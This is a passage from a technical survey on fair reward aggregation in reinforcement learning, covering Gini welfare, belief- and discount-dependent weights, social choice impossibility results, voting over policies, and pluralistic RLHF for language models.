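$$\max_{\mu,\,t,\,d}\ \sum_{k=1}^n c_k\Big(k\,t_k-\sum_{i=1}^n d_{ik}\Big)$$

subject to

$$d_{ik}\ \ge\ t_k-\sum_{s,x}\mu(s,x)R_i(s,x),\qquad d_{ik}\ge 0,$$

and to the same conditions on the occupancy measure $\mu$ as in the programme for Nash welfare. For ten people, this adds 110 variables and 100 constraints, apart from the sign restrictions. If some $c_k$ is negative, the solver can raise the score without limit by increasing $d_{ik}$, so the programme fails when any weight is larger than the one before it.

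Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, start from the minimum over assignments instead. Finding the assignment with the lowest total is a standard matching problem. Its dual has a price $\lambda_i$ for each weight and a price $\nu_j$ for each person, and maximises the sum of all the prices subject to

$$\lambda_i+\nu_j\ \le\ w_i\,J_j\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

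This version adds only 20 variables and 100 constraints for ten people. The order of the weights doesn't affect its result, so a designer who enters (0.25, 0.75) gets the best policy for (0.75, 0.25).

### Discounted and average reward

Siddique and colleagues brought Gini welfare into deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of tables of values. They apply the welfare function to expected returns, so the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts, as earlier sections showed for all such criteria.

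They also consider the long-run average reward per step. If the agent can get from any state to any other, the starting state has no lasting effect on what it can achieve, so an agent that replans later has no reason to change course. They claim that some stationary policy is then optimal and gives the same average rewards from every start. This holds if, as Luo and Pappas assume, every stationary policy settles into one recurring set of states, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for whichever person's door it is at, and nothing on a step when it moves to the other door. By making each stay longer than the last, it can bring both averages to 0.5. A stationary policy that moves with probability $\varepsilon$ gives each person only $0.5(1-\varepsilon)$, and one that never moves serves one person forever. Stationary policies can therefore get arbitrarily close to 0.5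 for both people but can't reach it.

Most deep-learning algorithms use discounted rewards, so Siddique and colleagues bound how much average welfare the agent loses by training on them. The maximum loss is

$$\bar R\,(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{\sigma_1}{\gamma-(1-\gamma)\sigma_1}+\frac{\sigma_2}{\gamma-(1-\gamma)\sigma_2}\right),$$

where $\bar R$ measures the size of the rewards, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ indicate how slowly the two optimal policies settle into their long-run behaviour. If both are 10, the bound is about $0.22\bar R$ at $\gamma=0.99$ and $0.02\bar R$ at $\gamma=0.999$. The paper defines $\sigma$ as the spectral radius of a matrix, but the proof needs the matrix's norm, which can be larger.

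### Learning with neural networks

Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms. Their version of DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, estimates a vector of returns for each action and picks the action with the highest Gini welfare. They note that this moves the objective from the welfare of expected returns towards expected welfare. The adapted DQN is not guaranteed to maximise expected welfare either, because its update includes the latest reward but none of the earlier ones.

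The other two algorithms, A2C and PPO, use policy gradients, which suit the stated objective better. Each update sorts the current estimates of $J$ and follows

$$\nabla W(J)=\sum_i w_{\text{rank}(i)}\,\nabla J_i.$$

In the worked example with weights of (0.75, 0.25), the objective's slope with respect to $q$ is 0.25 below 2/3 and −1.25 above it. The agent therefore moves towards 2/3 from either side, but the slope doesn't shrink as the agent gets closer, so it will overshoot unless its step size shrinks. When two people's returns are nearly equal, a small estimation error can also swap their weights.

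They tested the algorithms in three simulated environments:

- Species conservation has two objectives, the densities of sea otters and of the abalone they eat. The agent can introduce otters, control their numbers, act against poachers, divide its effort between the last two, or do nothing.
- Traffic control has four objectives, the waiting times on the four roads into an intersection. The agent chooses which lanes get a green light.
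- Data-centre control has 16 objectives, one for each computer that shares a network. The agent sets each computer's bandwidth.

The experiments used 50 random seeds per agent in the first two environments and 20 in the third. In every comparison, the Gini version of an algorithm had higher Gini welfare and less relative variation between objectives than the original. The originals did better on average density and average waiting time, as expected, since they roughly optimise those averages. In traffic control, Gini PPO had the highest Gini welfare, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.99999 made little difference. The paper plots these scores but does not list the numbers.

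### Trained for fairness or adjusted afterwards

The 2026 paper on inference-time alignment by Siddique and colleagues lists figures for agents trained on Gini welfare and agents adjusted towards it after training. In one test, an agent collects three kinds of resource in a four-room maze. The table gives averages over runs, with ten seeds per method.

| Agent | Total | Least-collected resource | Most-collected resource |
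|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the total | 290.0 | 0.03 | 262.6 |
| PPO, adjusted afterwards | 296.5 | 0.22 | 208.1 |
| PPO, trained on Gini welfare | 280.1 | 57.1 | 146.0 |
| A2C, trained on the total | 281.2 | 0.18 | 200.5 |
| A2C, adjusted afterwards | 269.2 | 0.33 | 169.9 |
| A2C, trained on Gini welfare | 257.2 | 2.8 | 146.7 |
| DQN, trained on the total | 286.4 | 0.31 | 231.2 |
| DQN, adjusted afterwards | 287.4 | 0.25 | 184.1 |
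| DQN, trained on Gini welfare | 285.8 | 0.24 | 213.9 |

Only PPO trained on Gini welfare collected much of every resource. Adjusting ordinary PPO after training reduced inequality mainly by raising the middle resource from about 27 to 88, while the lowest stayed near zero. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the averages in the table give Gini scores of about 45 for ordinary PPO, 55 for the adjusted version and 75 for the version trained on Gini welfare. The adjustment achieved about a third of the improvement that came from training on Gini welfare.

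The adjustment method may explain this. It multiplies each action's original probability by $e^{\lambda Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's estimated effect on future Gini welfare and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. An action that the original agent almost never takes therefore stays rare unless its estimated benefit is large. The estimate also assumes that the agent returns to roughly its original behaviour after this one action, so it undervalues the first step of a long detour to a neglected resource.

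Training on Gini welfare doesn't guarantee a fair result either. In the crop-harvesting environment described earlier, the lowest return for any crop was 0.00 with Gini A2C and 0.05 with Gini DQN.

### When the parties are interchangeable

In a weakly coupled decision process, each party has its own state and reward, and only a shared budget links the parties. For example, machines might wear out independently but share a repair crew. The linear programme is impractical here because it needs a variable for every combination of the parties' states and actions. Ten machines, each with four possible conditions, have 1,048,576 joint states.

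If the machines are identical, the designer can maximise the average return, as with the interchangeable taxi drivers in the previous section. Tu and colleagues prove this for Gini welfare, provided the policy doesn't depend on which machine is which. The best such policy is optimal for every set of decreasing weights. It depends only on how many machines are in each condition, so there are 286 possible counts instead of a million joint states.

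Existing methods for maximising the average then apply. One is the Whittle index policy, which scores each machine by its condition and selects those with the highest scores for repair. For more general problems, Tu and colleagues train a neural network on the proportion of machines in each condition, so that the method can scale to larger groups. They test it on machine replacement, with the Whittle index policy as a benchmark.

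Tu and colleagues (2026) add a platform with its own state, decisions and reward, such as a taxi company that sets prices. The objective is the platform's return plus a fairness score for the drivers. A network outputs how many drivers take each action, and a random draw selects which ones. They tested this method on machine replacement and on a taxi pricing and relocation simulation calibrated with New York trip records. They found that it balanced fairness and efficiency better than the benchmark methods.

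### Choosing the weights after training

The weights matter when the parties differ, and the people affected may not agree on them before training. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a single network that takes the weights as input. The weights vary at random during training, so users can choose them afterwards. The basic algorithm is a form of Q-learning. A second version adds running totals to the state, and a third also randomises its actions.

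The experiments compared these algorithms with three methods that learn a set of policies without a fairness objective. The environments were species conservation, resource gathering on a grid, and an online shop that chooses which of seven products to advertise. With five random seeds, the new algorithms had the highest Gini welfare in all three environments. They also covered the range of possible trade-offs about as well as the other methods. Coverage is usually measured by hypervolume, the volume of return vectors above a worst-case point that at least one learned policy matches or exceeds. The randomising version had a hypervolume of 24.4 in resource gathering, against 17.5 for the best alternative. Its leads in species conservation (2.91 against 2.82) and advertising (10.62 against 10.55) were smaller than the variation between runs.

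The policies that maximise some weighted sum are guaranteed to include one with the highest Gini welfare only if they include randomised mixtures. Siddique and colleagues claim that this always holds, but their proof finds a best policy separately for each assignment of weights and then treats these policies as one. When the delivery robot must choose deterministically, for example, c has the highest Gini welfare under weights of (2/3, 1/3), but it doesn't maximise any weighted sum with non-negative weights.

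Gini weights let users choose how strongly to favor whichever objective is doing worse, but not which objective matters more. In species conservation, Siddique and colleagues tested weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) that the network hadn't seen in training. In an ordinary weighted sum, one of the two unequal settings would favor otters and the other abalone. Gini weights apply to ranks instead of species, so both settings become (0.9, 0.1) when sorted into decreasing order.

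### What the weights cost

A designer can choose weights for two people by deciding how much of a transfer may be lost before it stops being worthwhile. The choice is less intuitive with more people. In their 2020 experiments, Siddique and colleagues make each weight half the one before. With 16 computers, the worst-off one gets half the total weight, and a gain for it counts 32,768 times as much as the same gain for the best-off one. It would count only 31 times as much under the weights that correspond to the ordinary Gini coefficient.

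The smallest weight limits how much total return the designer can lose. If no return is negative, Gini welfare is at least $w_n$ times the total, as Siddique and colleagues point out in their paper on inference-time alignment. It also never exceeds the average return. These two bounds imply that the best Gini policy keeps at least a fraction $nw_n$ of the highest possible total. For two people with weights of (0.75, 0.25), this guarantees half, and in the worked example the robot keeps two-thirds. For 16 people, the ordinary Gini weights guarantee a sixteenth, and the halving weights only about 0.02%. Max-min gives no such guarantee because its smallest weight is 0.

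Actual losses can be much smaller than these limits. In the four-room maze, PPO trained on Gini welfare collected 3% less in total than PPO trained on the total. In crop harvesting, it collected 31% less. But the adjusted agents collected higher totals than PPO trained on the total in both environments, so it had not found the highest total in either. Compared with the adjusted agents, PPO trained on Gini welfare collected 5.5% less in the maze and 40% less in crop harvesting.

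## Do fixed weights survive differences in belief and patience?

Gini weights shift between people as their returns change, whereas a weighted sum keeps each person's weight fixed. Harsanyi's theorem supports fixed weights, but it assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. The weighted sums in earlier sections also used one discount factor for all objectives. If people differ in beliefs or patience, even a group that accepts weighted sums may need weights that change over time.

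### Different beliefs about the environment

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build an agent together but disagree about how its environment works. Each party judges a policy by its own utility function and its own probabilities. Let $P_i(h)$ be the probability that party $i$ gave in advance to the agent's observations so far, given the actions it took. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some initial weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, it always chooses the action $x$ that maximises

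$$w_1P_1(h)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid h,x]+w_2P_2(h)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2\mid h,x].$$

The agent uses each party's own beliefs to estimate that party's prospects, and it shifts weight towards the party whose beliefs predicted the observations better. If the parties have the same beliefs, $P_1(h)$ and $P_2(h)$ are equal, so the relative weights never change.

Suppose A thinks a coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads on every toss, B thinks the chance is 0.1, and their initial weights are equal. After one head, A's weight is $0.5\times0.9=0.45$ and B's is 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. A second head makes the ratio 81 to 1, while a tail instead returns it to 1 to 1. After seven heads and three tails, the ratio is $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1, even though A's estimate also differs from the observed frequency of 0.7.

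A Pareto-optimal policy maximises $w_1\mathbb{E}_1[U_1]+w_2\mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$ for some initial weights. Suppose a hidden random draw picks one party, with probabilities $w_1$ and $w_2$. The environment then works as that party believes, and the agent's score is that party's utility, so the expected score is the same weighted sum. The weights follow Bayes' rule because the agent's observations are evidence about which party was picked, and the probability of each party given those observations is proportional to $w_iP_i(h)$.

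*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the theorem with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9\times30=27$. Splitting the cake in half gives each of them 20.

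No fixed weights achieve this. If Alice has between a third and two-thirds of the total weight, the robot shares the cake whatever its colour. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. This result depends on the option of sharing. In the delivery example, equal weights tie a with b, so the robot could settle a similar bet by using the colour to break the tie.

(The theorem needs one correction in Critch and Russell's version, which allows weights of zero. Critch counts a policy as Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both parties, and zero weights are fine under that definition. Critch and Russell use the usual, stricter definition, so both weights must be positive.)

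A Markov reward can still handle a single cake because the colour is part of the state, so the designer can give Alice's share more weight when the cake is red. With a series of coin tosses, however, the right weights depend on how many more heads than tails have come up, so the reward depends on the past unless the designer adds this difference to the state.

### Will the loser keep to the agreement?

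Both parties accept the shifting weights in advance because each expects to gain from them. Alice expects her share of the weight to rise from 0.5 to an average of $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$ once the robot has seen the cake, and Bob expects the same for himself. In general, nobody expects their own share to fall, because they don't expect another person's beliefs to predict better than their own.

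Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would rather share. He has nothing to offer Alice in return, but the agreement may not hold if he can back out. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the parties must remain willing to honour the contract after it has settled their bets. Suppose either person could withdraw after seeing the cake and secure a value of 10 alone. Sharing would then be the only outcome that keeps both in the agreement, and each would expect 20 instead of 27.

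The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice learned that Bob was 90% sure of green, she might wonder what evidence he had. Critch suggests that a party could give up some weight for such evidence, but leaves open how to arrange the trade and how to stop parties from misreporting their beliefs.

Pitis points out that this kind of bet is also inefficient for the group when the agent is better informed than the people it serves. If the robot knows that the cake has a 90% chance of being red, the bet has an expected value of 27 for Alice and 3 for Bob. The total is 30, compared with 40 from sharing.

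### Can the group adopt a single belief?

A group could try to avoid bets by first agreeing on one set of probabilities and one utility function. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied procedures that derive the group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. They proved that if such a procedure must also adopt any belief that all members share and make Pareto-optimal decisions, it lets one member dictate the group's beliefs.

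Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) reaches a similar conclusion from Leonard Savage's axioms, which derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* covers the case of two people. If they differ in both beliefs and tastes, a group that satisfies Pareto indifference must either copy one person's preferences completely (a dictatorship) or reverse them. Under strong Pareto, even a dictatorship fails, because the group must respect the other person's preferences whenever the dictator is indifferent.

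The cake shows why. By the same reasoning as in Harsanyi's theorem, the group must maximise $a_1U_1+a_2U_2$ for some weights. If $u_A(x)$ and $u_B(x)$ are the values of division $x$ to Alice and Bob, the two colours contribute

$$\begin{aligned}\text{red:}&\quad 0.9\,a_1u_A(x)+0.1\,a_2u_B(x)\\ \text{green:}&\quad 0.1\,a_1u_A(x)+0.9\,a_2u_B(x).\end{aligned}$$

If the group had one belief and one utility function, these two lines would each equal a probability times the same function of $x$. But the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 81 times as high in the red line as in the green one, so the lines can have this form only if $a_1$ or $a_2$ is zero.

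Critch and Russell's robot avoids the impossibility because the value it places on a division depends on the cake's colour. Mongin shows that such state-dependent utilities always remove the conflict, but objects that they leave the group without definite beliefs. With equal weights, for example, the term for a red cake is $0.45u_A+0.05u_B$. This is consistent with a 50% chance of red and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, or with a 90% chance of red and weights of 0.5 and about 0.056, and the robot makes the same choices either way.

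The alternative is to weaken the Pareto condition. Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because they disagree about the colour, and they can't both be right to expect 27. A group might therefore follow a unanimous preference only when its members also agree on the relevant probabilities. It can then use weighted averages of both beliefs and utilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a problem even for this weaker condition. People may agree on a probability only because they have different private information. For example, Alice and Bob might each think an event has a 50% chance when pooling their evidence would show that it is almost certain.

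*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) also requires the group to update its preferences by Bayes' rule as it learns. Under a minimal Pareto condition and continuity, the group must still combine values linearly, but it must combine beliefs geometrically, by multiplying powers of the individual probabilities and rescaling. With equal powers, beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 combine to 0.75, compared with an ordinary average of 0.7. In the cake example, the geometric combination is 0.5, so a group that weights Alice and Bob equally shares the cake, even though both would rather bet.

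### Different discount factors

Weights can also shift when everyone agrees about the environment but some people are more patient than others. Suppose the delivery robot serves either A or B at every step, with equal initial weights. A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.5. Measured from the start, a delivery three steps away is worth 0.729 to A and 0.125 to B. The two tie at the first step, and the robot should serve A at every step after that.

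If the first delivery goes to B and all later ones go to A, the discounted returns are 9 for A and 1 for B. Tossing a fair coin at every step would give A only 5, while B would still get 1. So B loses nothing by agreeing in advance to receive only the first delivery. But after the first step, B will receive nothing more and would want to renegotiate, as Bob would after seeing a red cake.

If the robot resets the weights to be equal at every step, each new plan starts with a tie. Breaking the tie the same way each time would send every delivery to B, and A would never get its planned deliveries. Pitis gives an example without ties, in which an agent chooses between work and play. Work earns 0.3 per step with a discount factor of 0.9, and play earns 0.5 with a factor of 0.5.

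| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| always play | 1.00 |
| always work | 3.00 |
| play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the next day, an agent with the same fixed weights faces the same choice and postpones work again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no fixed weights avoid this in general. The proof assumes that the group and its members satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and are dynamically consistent, meaning that today's ranking of tomorrow's plans matches tomorrow's ranking. It also assumes that the group satisfies Pareto indifference, allows for any individual preferences and gives everyone some influence.

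Suppose two plans differ only from tomorrow onwards, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the differences in their value to the two parties, measured tomorrow. The difference for the group, measured today, is $w_1\gamma_1D_1+w_2\gamma_2D_2$. If the group uses the same weights tomorrow and has its own discount factor $\gamma$, this must also equal $\gamma(w_1D_1+w_2D_2)$. Setting $D_2=0$ gives $\gamma=\gamma_1$, and setting $D_1=0$ gives $\gamma=\gamma_2$. These can't both be true if the parties' discount factors differ.

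The agent can avoid this by multiplying each party's weight by that party's discount factor at every step. With initial weights of 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the weights after three steps are 0.729 and 0.125, or about 85% and 15% of the total. After ten steps, the ratio is about 357 to 1. In the work example, the weights after one step are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. Working is then worth $0.9\times0.3=0.27$ and playing $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, so the agent starts work as planned.

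The resulting reward breaks memorylessness, but the designer can restore the Markov property by adding one number, $y_i$, to the state for each objective. Each $y_i$ starts at 1, and the agent multiplies it by $\gamma_i/\gamma$ after every step. The reward is then $\sum_i w_iy_iR_i$, discounted by $\gamma$. If $\gamma=0.9$, the number for work stays at 1, while the number for play falls to 0.56, 0.31 and 0.17 over the first three steps. Pitis leaves open which $\gamma$ the group should use, but the choice doesn't affect the ranking of plans from the start, because $\gamma$ cancels out of the total.

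With constant discount factors, the added numbers depend only on how much time has passed. If the factors vary with the state and action, the numbers also depend on past states and actions. If the parties differ in beliefs as well as patience, party $i$'s weight after $t$ steps becomes $w_i\gamma_i^tP_i(h)$. After three steps, A's weight would be 5.8 times B's if they differed only in patience, but B's would be larger if B had considered the observed evidence nine times as likely as A had.

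### Is a patient group bound to be inconsistent?

Economists have proved similar results about people who consume something jointly. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) imagine a couple with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 who choose the option with the higher sum of their discounted utilities. The couple prefer 10 units of utility each today to 15 each tomorrow, because the totals are 20 and 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, and the couple prefer to wait. Jackson and Yariv prove that whenever discount factors differ, any method of combining preferences that respects unanimity is either dictatorial or time-inconsistent. In their laboratory experiments, people chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three-quarters of the choosers were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

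Jackson and Yariv compare their theorem with a result by Stéphane Zuber, who showed that a planner can combine preferences in a stationary and consistent way only if everyone has the same discount factor. Zuber lets each person have a separate stream of consumption, while Jackson and Yariv require at least some consumption to be common to everyone. This leaves fewer alternatives to compare, so their theorem needs a different proof. Pitis's theorem concerns policies in a Markov decision process and allows discount factors to depend on the state and action.

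Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency is too strict. It assumes that the group ranks future streams the same way at every date, a property called time invariance. A group without this property can still keep to its plans. Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum is time-consistent exactly when the weights are proportional to $w_i\gamma_i^t$, the same rule that Pitis later derived for policies. On the second day, the couple's weights would be 0.5 and 0.8 instead of equal, so they would still prefer to wait, as planned.

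These changing weights are equivalent to fixed weights on each person's lifetime utility, measured from the first day. Millner and Heal use this equivalence to defend the changing weights, with the example of twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune. A time-consistent planner gives each twin half and lets her spend it as she likes. Ten years later, Ada has spent far more of her share than Bertha. A planner who weights their futures equally at every date would now want to move money from Bertha to Ada, in effect penalising Bertha for saving. Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible when the decision-makers at different dates are different people, such as successive generations.

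In that case, letting the first generation's weights determine policy forever is hard to justify. Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which pulls each $y_i$ part of the way back to its initial value at every step:

$$y_i\ \leftarrow\ \eta\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}\,y_i+(1-\eta).$$

This version assumes that the initial weights $w_i$ stay the same for every generation. At $\eta=1$, the agent follows the first plan forever, and at $\eta=0$ it resets the weights at every step. In the work example with $\gamma=0.9$, the agent works whenever the weight on play is below 0.6. With $\eta=0.95$, this weight falls to 0.58 after one step and levels off at about 0.11 instead of zero, so the agent plays once and then works.

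Pitis also tests a case in which the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, once every ten steps. With $\eta=0.98$, the agent achieves a value of 3.198 for the first decision-maker, out of a possible 3.200. It plays once, works for 50 steps and then adopts the new pattern. With $\eta=0$, it plays for the first five steps, and the first decision-maker's value falls to 2.635.

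## What if the parties' rewards share no common scale?

Weights, fixed or shifting, multiply numbers that may not be comparable. If a designer learns A's reward by watching A choose between policies, the choices determine it only up to scale and shift. A ranks policies in the same order under $J_A$ as under $2J_A+3$, so the designer can't tell from A's choices which is right, but the group's decision may depend on which one the designer uses. In the delivery example, a and b tie on the sum of returns, but doubling A's returns makes a the only best policy. Max-min and Gini welfare also depend on the units, as earlier examples showed.

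### Rescaling and baselines

A simple remedy is to rescale each person's returns to run from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde J_i(\pi)=\frac{J_i(\pi)-\min J_i}{\max J_i-\min J_i}.$$

The designer can find each person's minimum and maximum return over all policies by solving two ordinary planning problems. Using these values to rescale the person's returns cancels any doubling or shift. Adding up the rescaled returns, as in Dhillon and Mertens's relative utilitarianism, still gives a single Markov reward, in which each person's weight is one divided by the difference between their maximum and minimum.

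The drawback is that the weights depend on policies that nobody wants. Suppose the delivery robot could also break A's window, with returns of (−9, 0). A's range grows from 1 to 10, so the rescaled difference between a and b shrinks to 0.1 for A but stays at 1 for B. The rescaled sum used to tie a with b, but maximizing it now means always serving B.

Rescaling a party's returns doesn't change how policies rank under Nash welfare, and neither does shifting them if the designer measures each return from a baseline policy. Adding 3 to all of A's returns also adds 3 to A's baseline, so A's gain over the baseline stays the same. But the parties have to agree on the baseline, because the best policy depends on it. If the baseline is staying at the depot, with returns of (0, 0), the best policy is the fair coin. If the robot already serves A half the time and is otherwise idle, the baseline is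 (0.5, 0), and the best policy serves A three-quarters of the time.

### Ranking policies by volume

In *Policy Aggregation*, Parand Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Ariel Procaccia avoid the need for a common scale by using only each person's ranking of policies. Ordinary voting rules need a finite list of candidates. The Borda count, for example, gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate. Here the candidates are policies, and there are usually far too many deterministic policies to list and infinitely many randomised ones.

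Alamdari and colleagues replace the count of beaten candidates with a share of the occupancy polytope $\mathcal O$:

$$F_i(\pi)=\frac{\text{volume of the policies in } \mathcal O \text{ that are no better for } i \text{ than } \pi}{\text{volume of } \mathcal O}.$$

This is the chance that a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope is no better for person $i$ than $\pi$. Rescaling or shifting person $i$'s reward doesn't change it.

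In the delivery example, the polytope is the triangle of probabilities for a, b and c. Option a has a share of 1 for A and 0 for B, option c has 0.4 for both, and the fair coin has about 0.58 for both. The coin therefore has the highest Borda score, 1.17, and the highest minimum share across the two people.

The same idea works for the proportional veto core, a fairness condition from Hervé Moulin's work on voting. It lets a given percentage of the voters veto the same percentage of the candidates. Here, a coalition with a fraction $s$ of the people blocks a policy if all its members prefer to it every policy in some set that fills more than $1-s$ of the polytope. In the delivery example, A alone can block any policy whose share for A is below 0.5, and B can block any policy whose share for B is below 0.5. Together they can block any policy that uses c. This leaves the mixtures of a and b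 that pick a with a probability between about 0.45 and 0.55.

To find such a policy, each of the $n$ people in turn removes slightly less than $1/n$ of the original volume, choosing the remaining policies they like least, so some policies are always left at the end. The order matters because if A goes first, B can remove nearly everything that remains and gets the end of the range that favors B.

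### What exists and what is hard to compute

A policy is $q$-quantile fair if its share is at least $q$ for everyone. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a policy with $q=1/e$, about 37%, always exists, however many people there are. The centroid of the polytope is such a policy because, by Grünbaum's inequality, any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side, and each person's reward defines one such cut.

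They also claim that no higher guarantee is possible, which is true, but their example doesn't prove it. In it, each of $\ell$ people wants a different one of $\ell$ actions, so choosing uniformly gives everyone a share of about 63% when $\ell$ is large. Reversing the rewards, so that each person dislikes a different action, does prove the claim. Some action must have a probability of at least $1/\ell$, and the person who dislikes it has a share of at most $(1-1/\ell)^{\ell-1}$, which approaches $1/e$ as $\ell$ grows.

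The centroid ignores what people want, and much better policies may exist. The max-quantile rule therefore searches for the highest possible $q$, using a linear programme to check whether some policy meets everyone's requirement at each value tried.

| Rule | Policy it selects | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | one that no coalition can block | efficient, given a way to estimate volumes |
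| Max-quantile | the one with the highest lowest share | efficient, given a way to estimate volumes |
| α-approval | the one whose share is at least α for the most people | easy for α up to 1/e, NP-hard above 7/8 |
| Plurality | the one that is optimal for the most people | NP-hard, even to get within a factor of roughly $\sqrt n$ |
| Borda | the one with the highest total share | unknown |

Plurality is computationally hard because it includes the maximum independent set problem. Suppose that for each pair of people who disagree, there is one state in which the agent can please only one of them. A policy can then be optimal for everyone in a group only if no two of them disagree, so the agent has to find the largest group without a disagreement.

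Alamdari and colleagues show that the max-quantile policy achieves at least about 37% of the best possible Borda score. They also give mixed-integer programmes for approval and Borda voting, but these aren't guaranteed to run quickly. In their experiments, they used an approximate linear programme for Borda instead, and every voting rule ran in under ten minutes.

Several policies can tie under these rules, and the usual tie-break is the highest total return. The parties' reward scales then affect the choice again, unless the designer has rescaled the returns.

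### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that can inspect one of five warehouses at a time. Each warehouse can be normal, risky or having an incident, which makes 243 states. People care about different warehouses, and their penalties for incidents vary widely in size. The researchers estimated each person's shares from 500,000 random policies and averaged the results over ten instances. The table gives the Gini index, where 0 means equality, and Nash welfare, both computed on rescaled returns.

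| Rule | Gini index, 5 people with one warehouse each | Nash welfare | Gini index, 10 people with random sets | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Max-min | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The voting rules do much better, but the comparison favors them because the sum and max-min used the original returns, whose scales differ by design, while the scores use rescaled ones. The experiment didn't test the sum and max-min on rescaled returns, so it can't show whether the gains come from voting or just from removing the differences in scale.

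### Language models trained for several groups

Most language models learn from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on that reward. The usual Bradley–Terry model sets the probability of choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ to

$$\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}.$$

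Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. The scale reflects how consistently people choose. If people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, its reward is 2.2 higher, and if they prefer it 60% of the time, its reward is 0.4 higher.

Fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons hides disagreement. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with three responses. Half the people value them at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half at 0, ½ and 1. The pooled comparisons are evenly split, so a single reward can't identify the middle response as a compromise. Zhong and colleagues learn a separate reward for each party and then maximise the sum, Nash welfare or the minimum. They say that Nash welfare and the minimum select the middle response, but this holds only for deterministic policies,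 because a coin toss between the two extremes also gives each party an expected reward of ½. With this method, the designer has to choose the welfare function openly, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also emphasises.

The max-min algorithm in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts users into groups by their choices, learns a reward for each group, and updates the language model at each step to raise the reward of the group whose expected reward is lowest. In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced short, positive ones.

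They then trained the model Tulu2-7B for two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original, for one of three pairs of groups.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.1 | 45.1 |

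The max-min model seems to have been trained on groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairest comparison. In the other two pairs, the model led the baseline in that row by only 2 and 3 points for the second group. The test used 50 prompts, so the standard error is about 7 points if each prompt counts once.

The method also compares the groups' learned rewards directly. Adding 10 to every reward for one group changes none of its predicted choices, but the other group would then always appear worse off and receive all the training. *MPO* (2025) presents max-min as a generalisation of weighted-sum training that uses the least favorable weights. Those weights also depend on the arbitrary shift.

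Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, avoid this problem by scoring every group from 0 to 1. Their models predict how people in different countries, or in different demographic groups in the United States, would answer survey questions. A group's score measures how closely the prediction matches the group's answers. The scores share a common scale, but they measure accuracy rather than how much a group cares.

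Their adaptive method gives more weight to groups with lower scores in recent training. A group that has averaged 0.7 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one that has averaged 0.8. The table compares this method with training on the average and on the minimum, using the largest model they tested, Llama-3.2-3B. Each cell gives the average score, then the worst group's score.

| Task | Before RLHF | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
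|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, predict shares of answers | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
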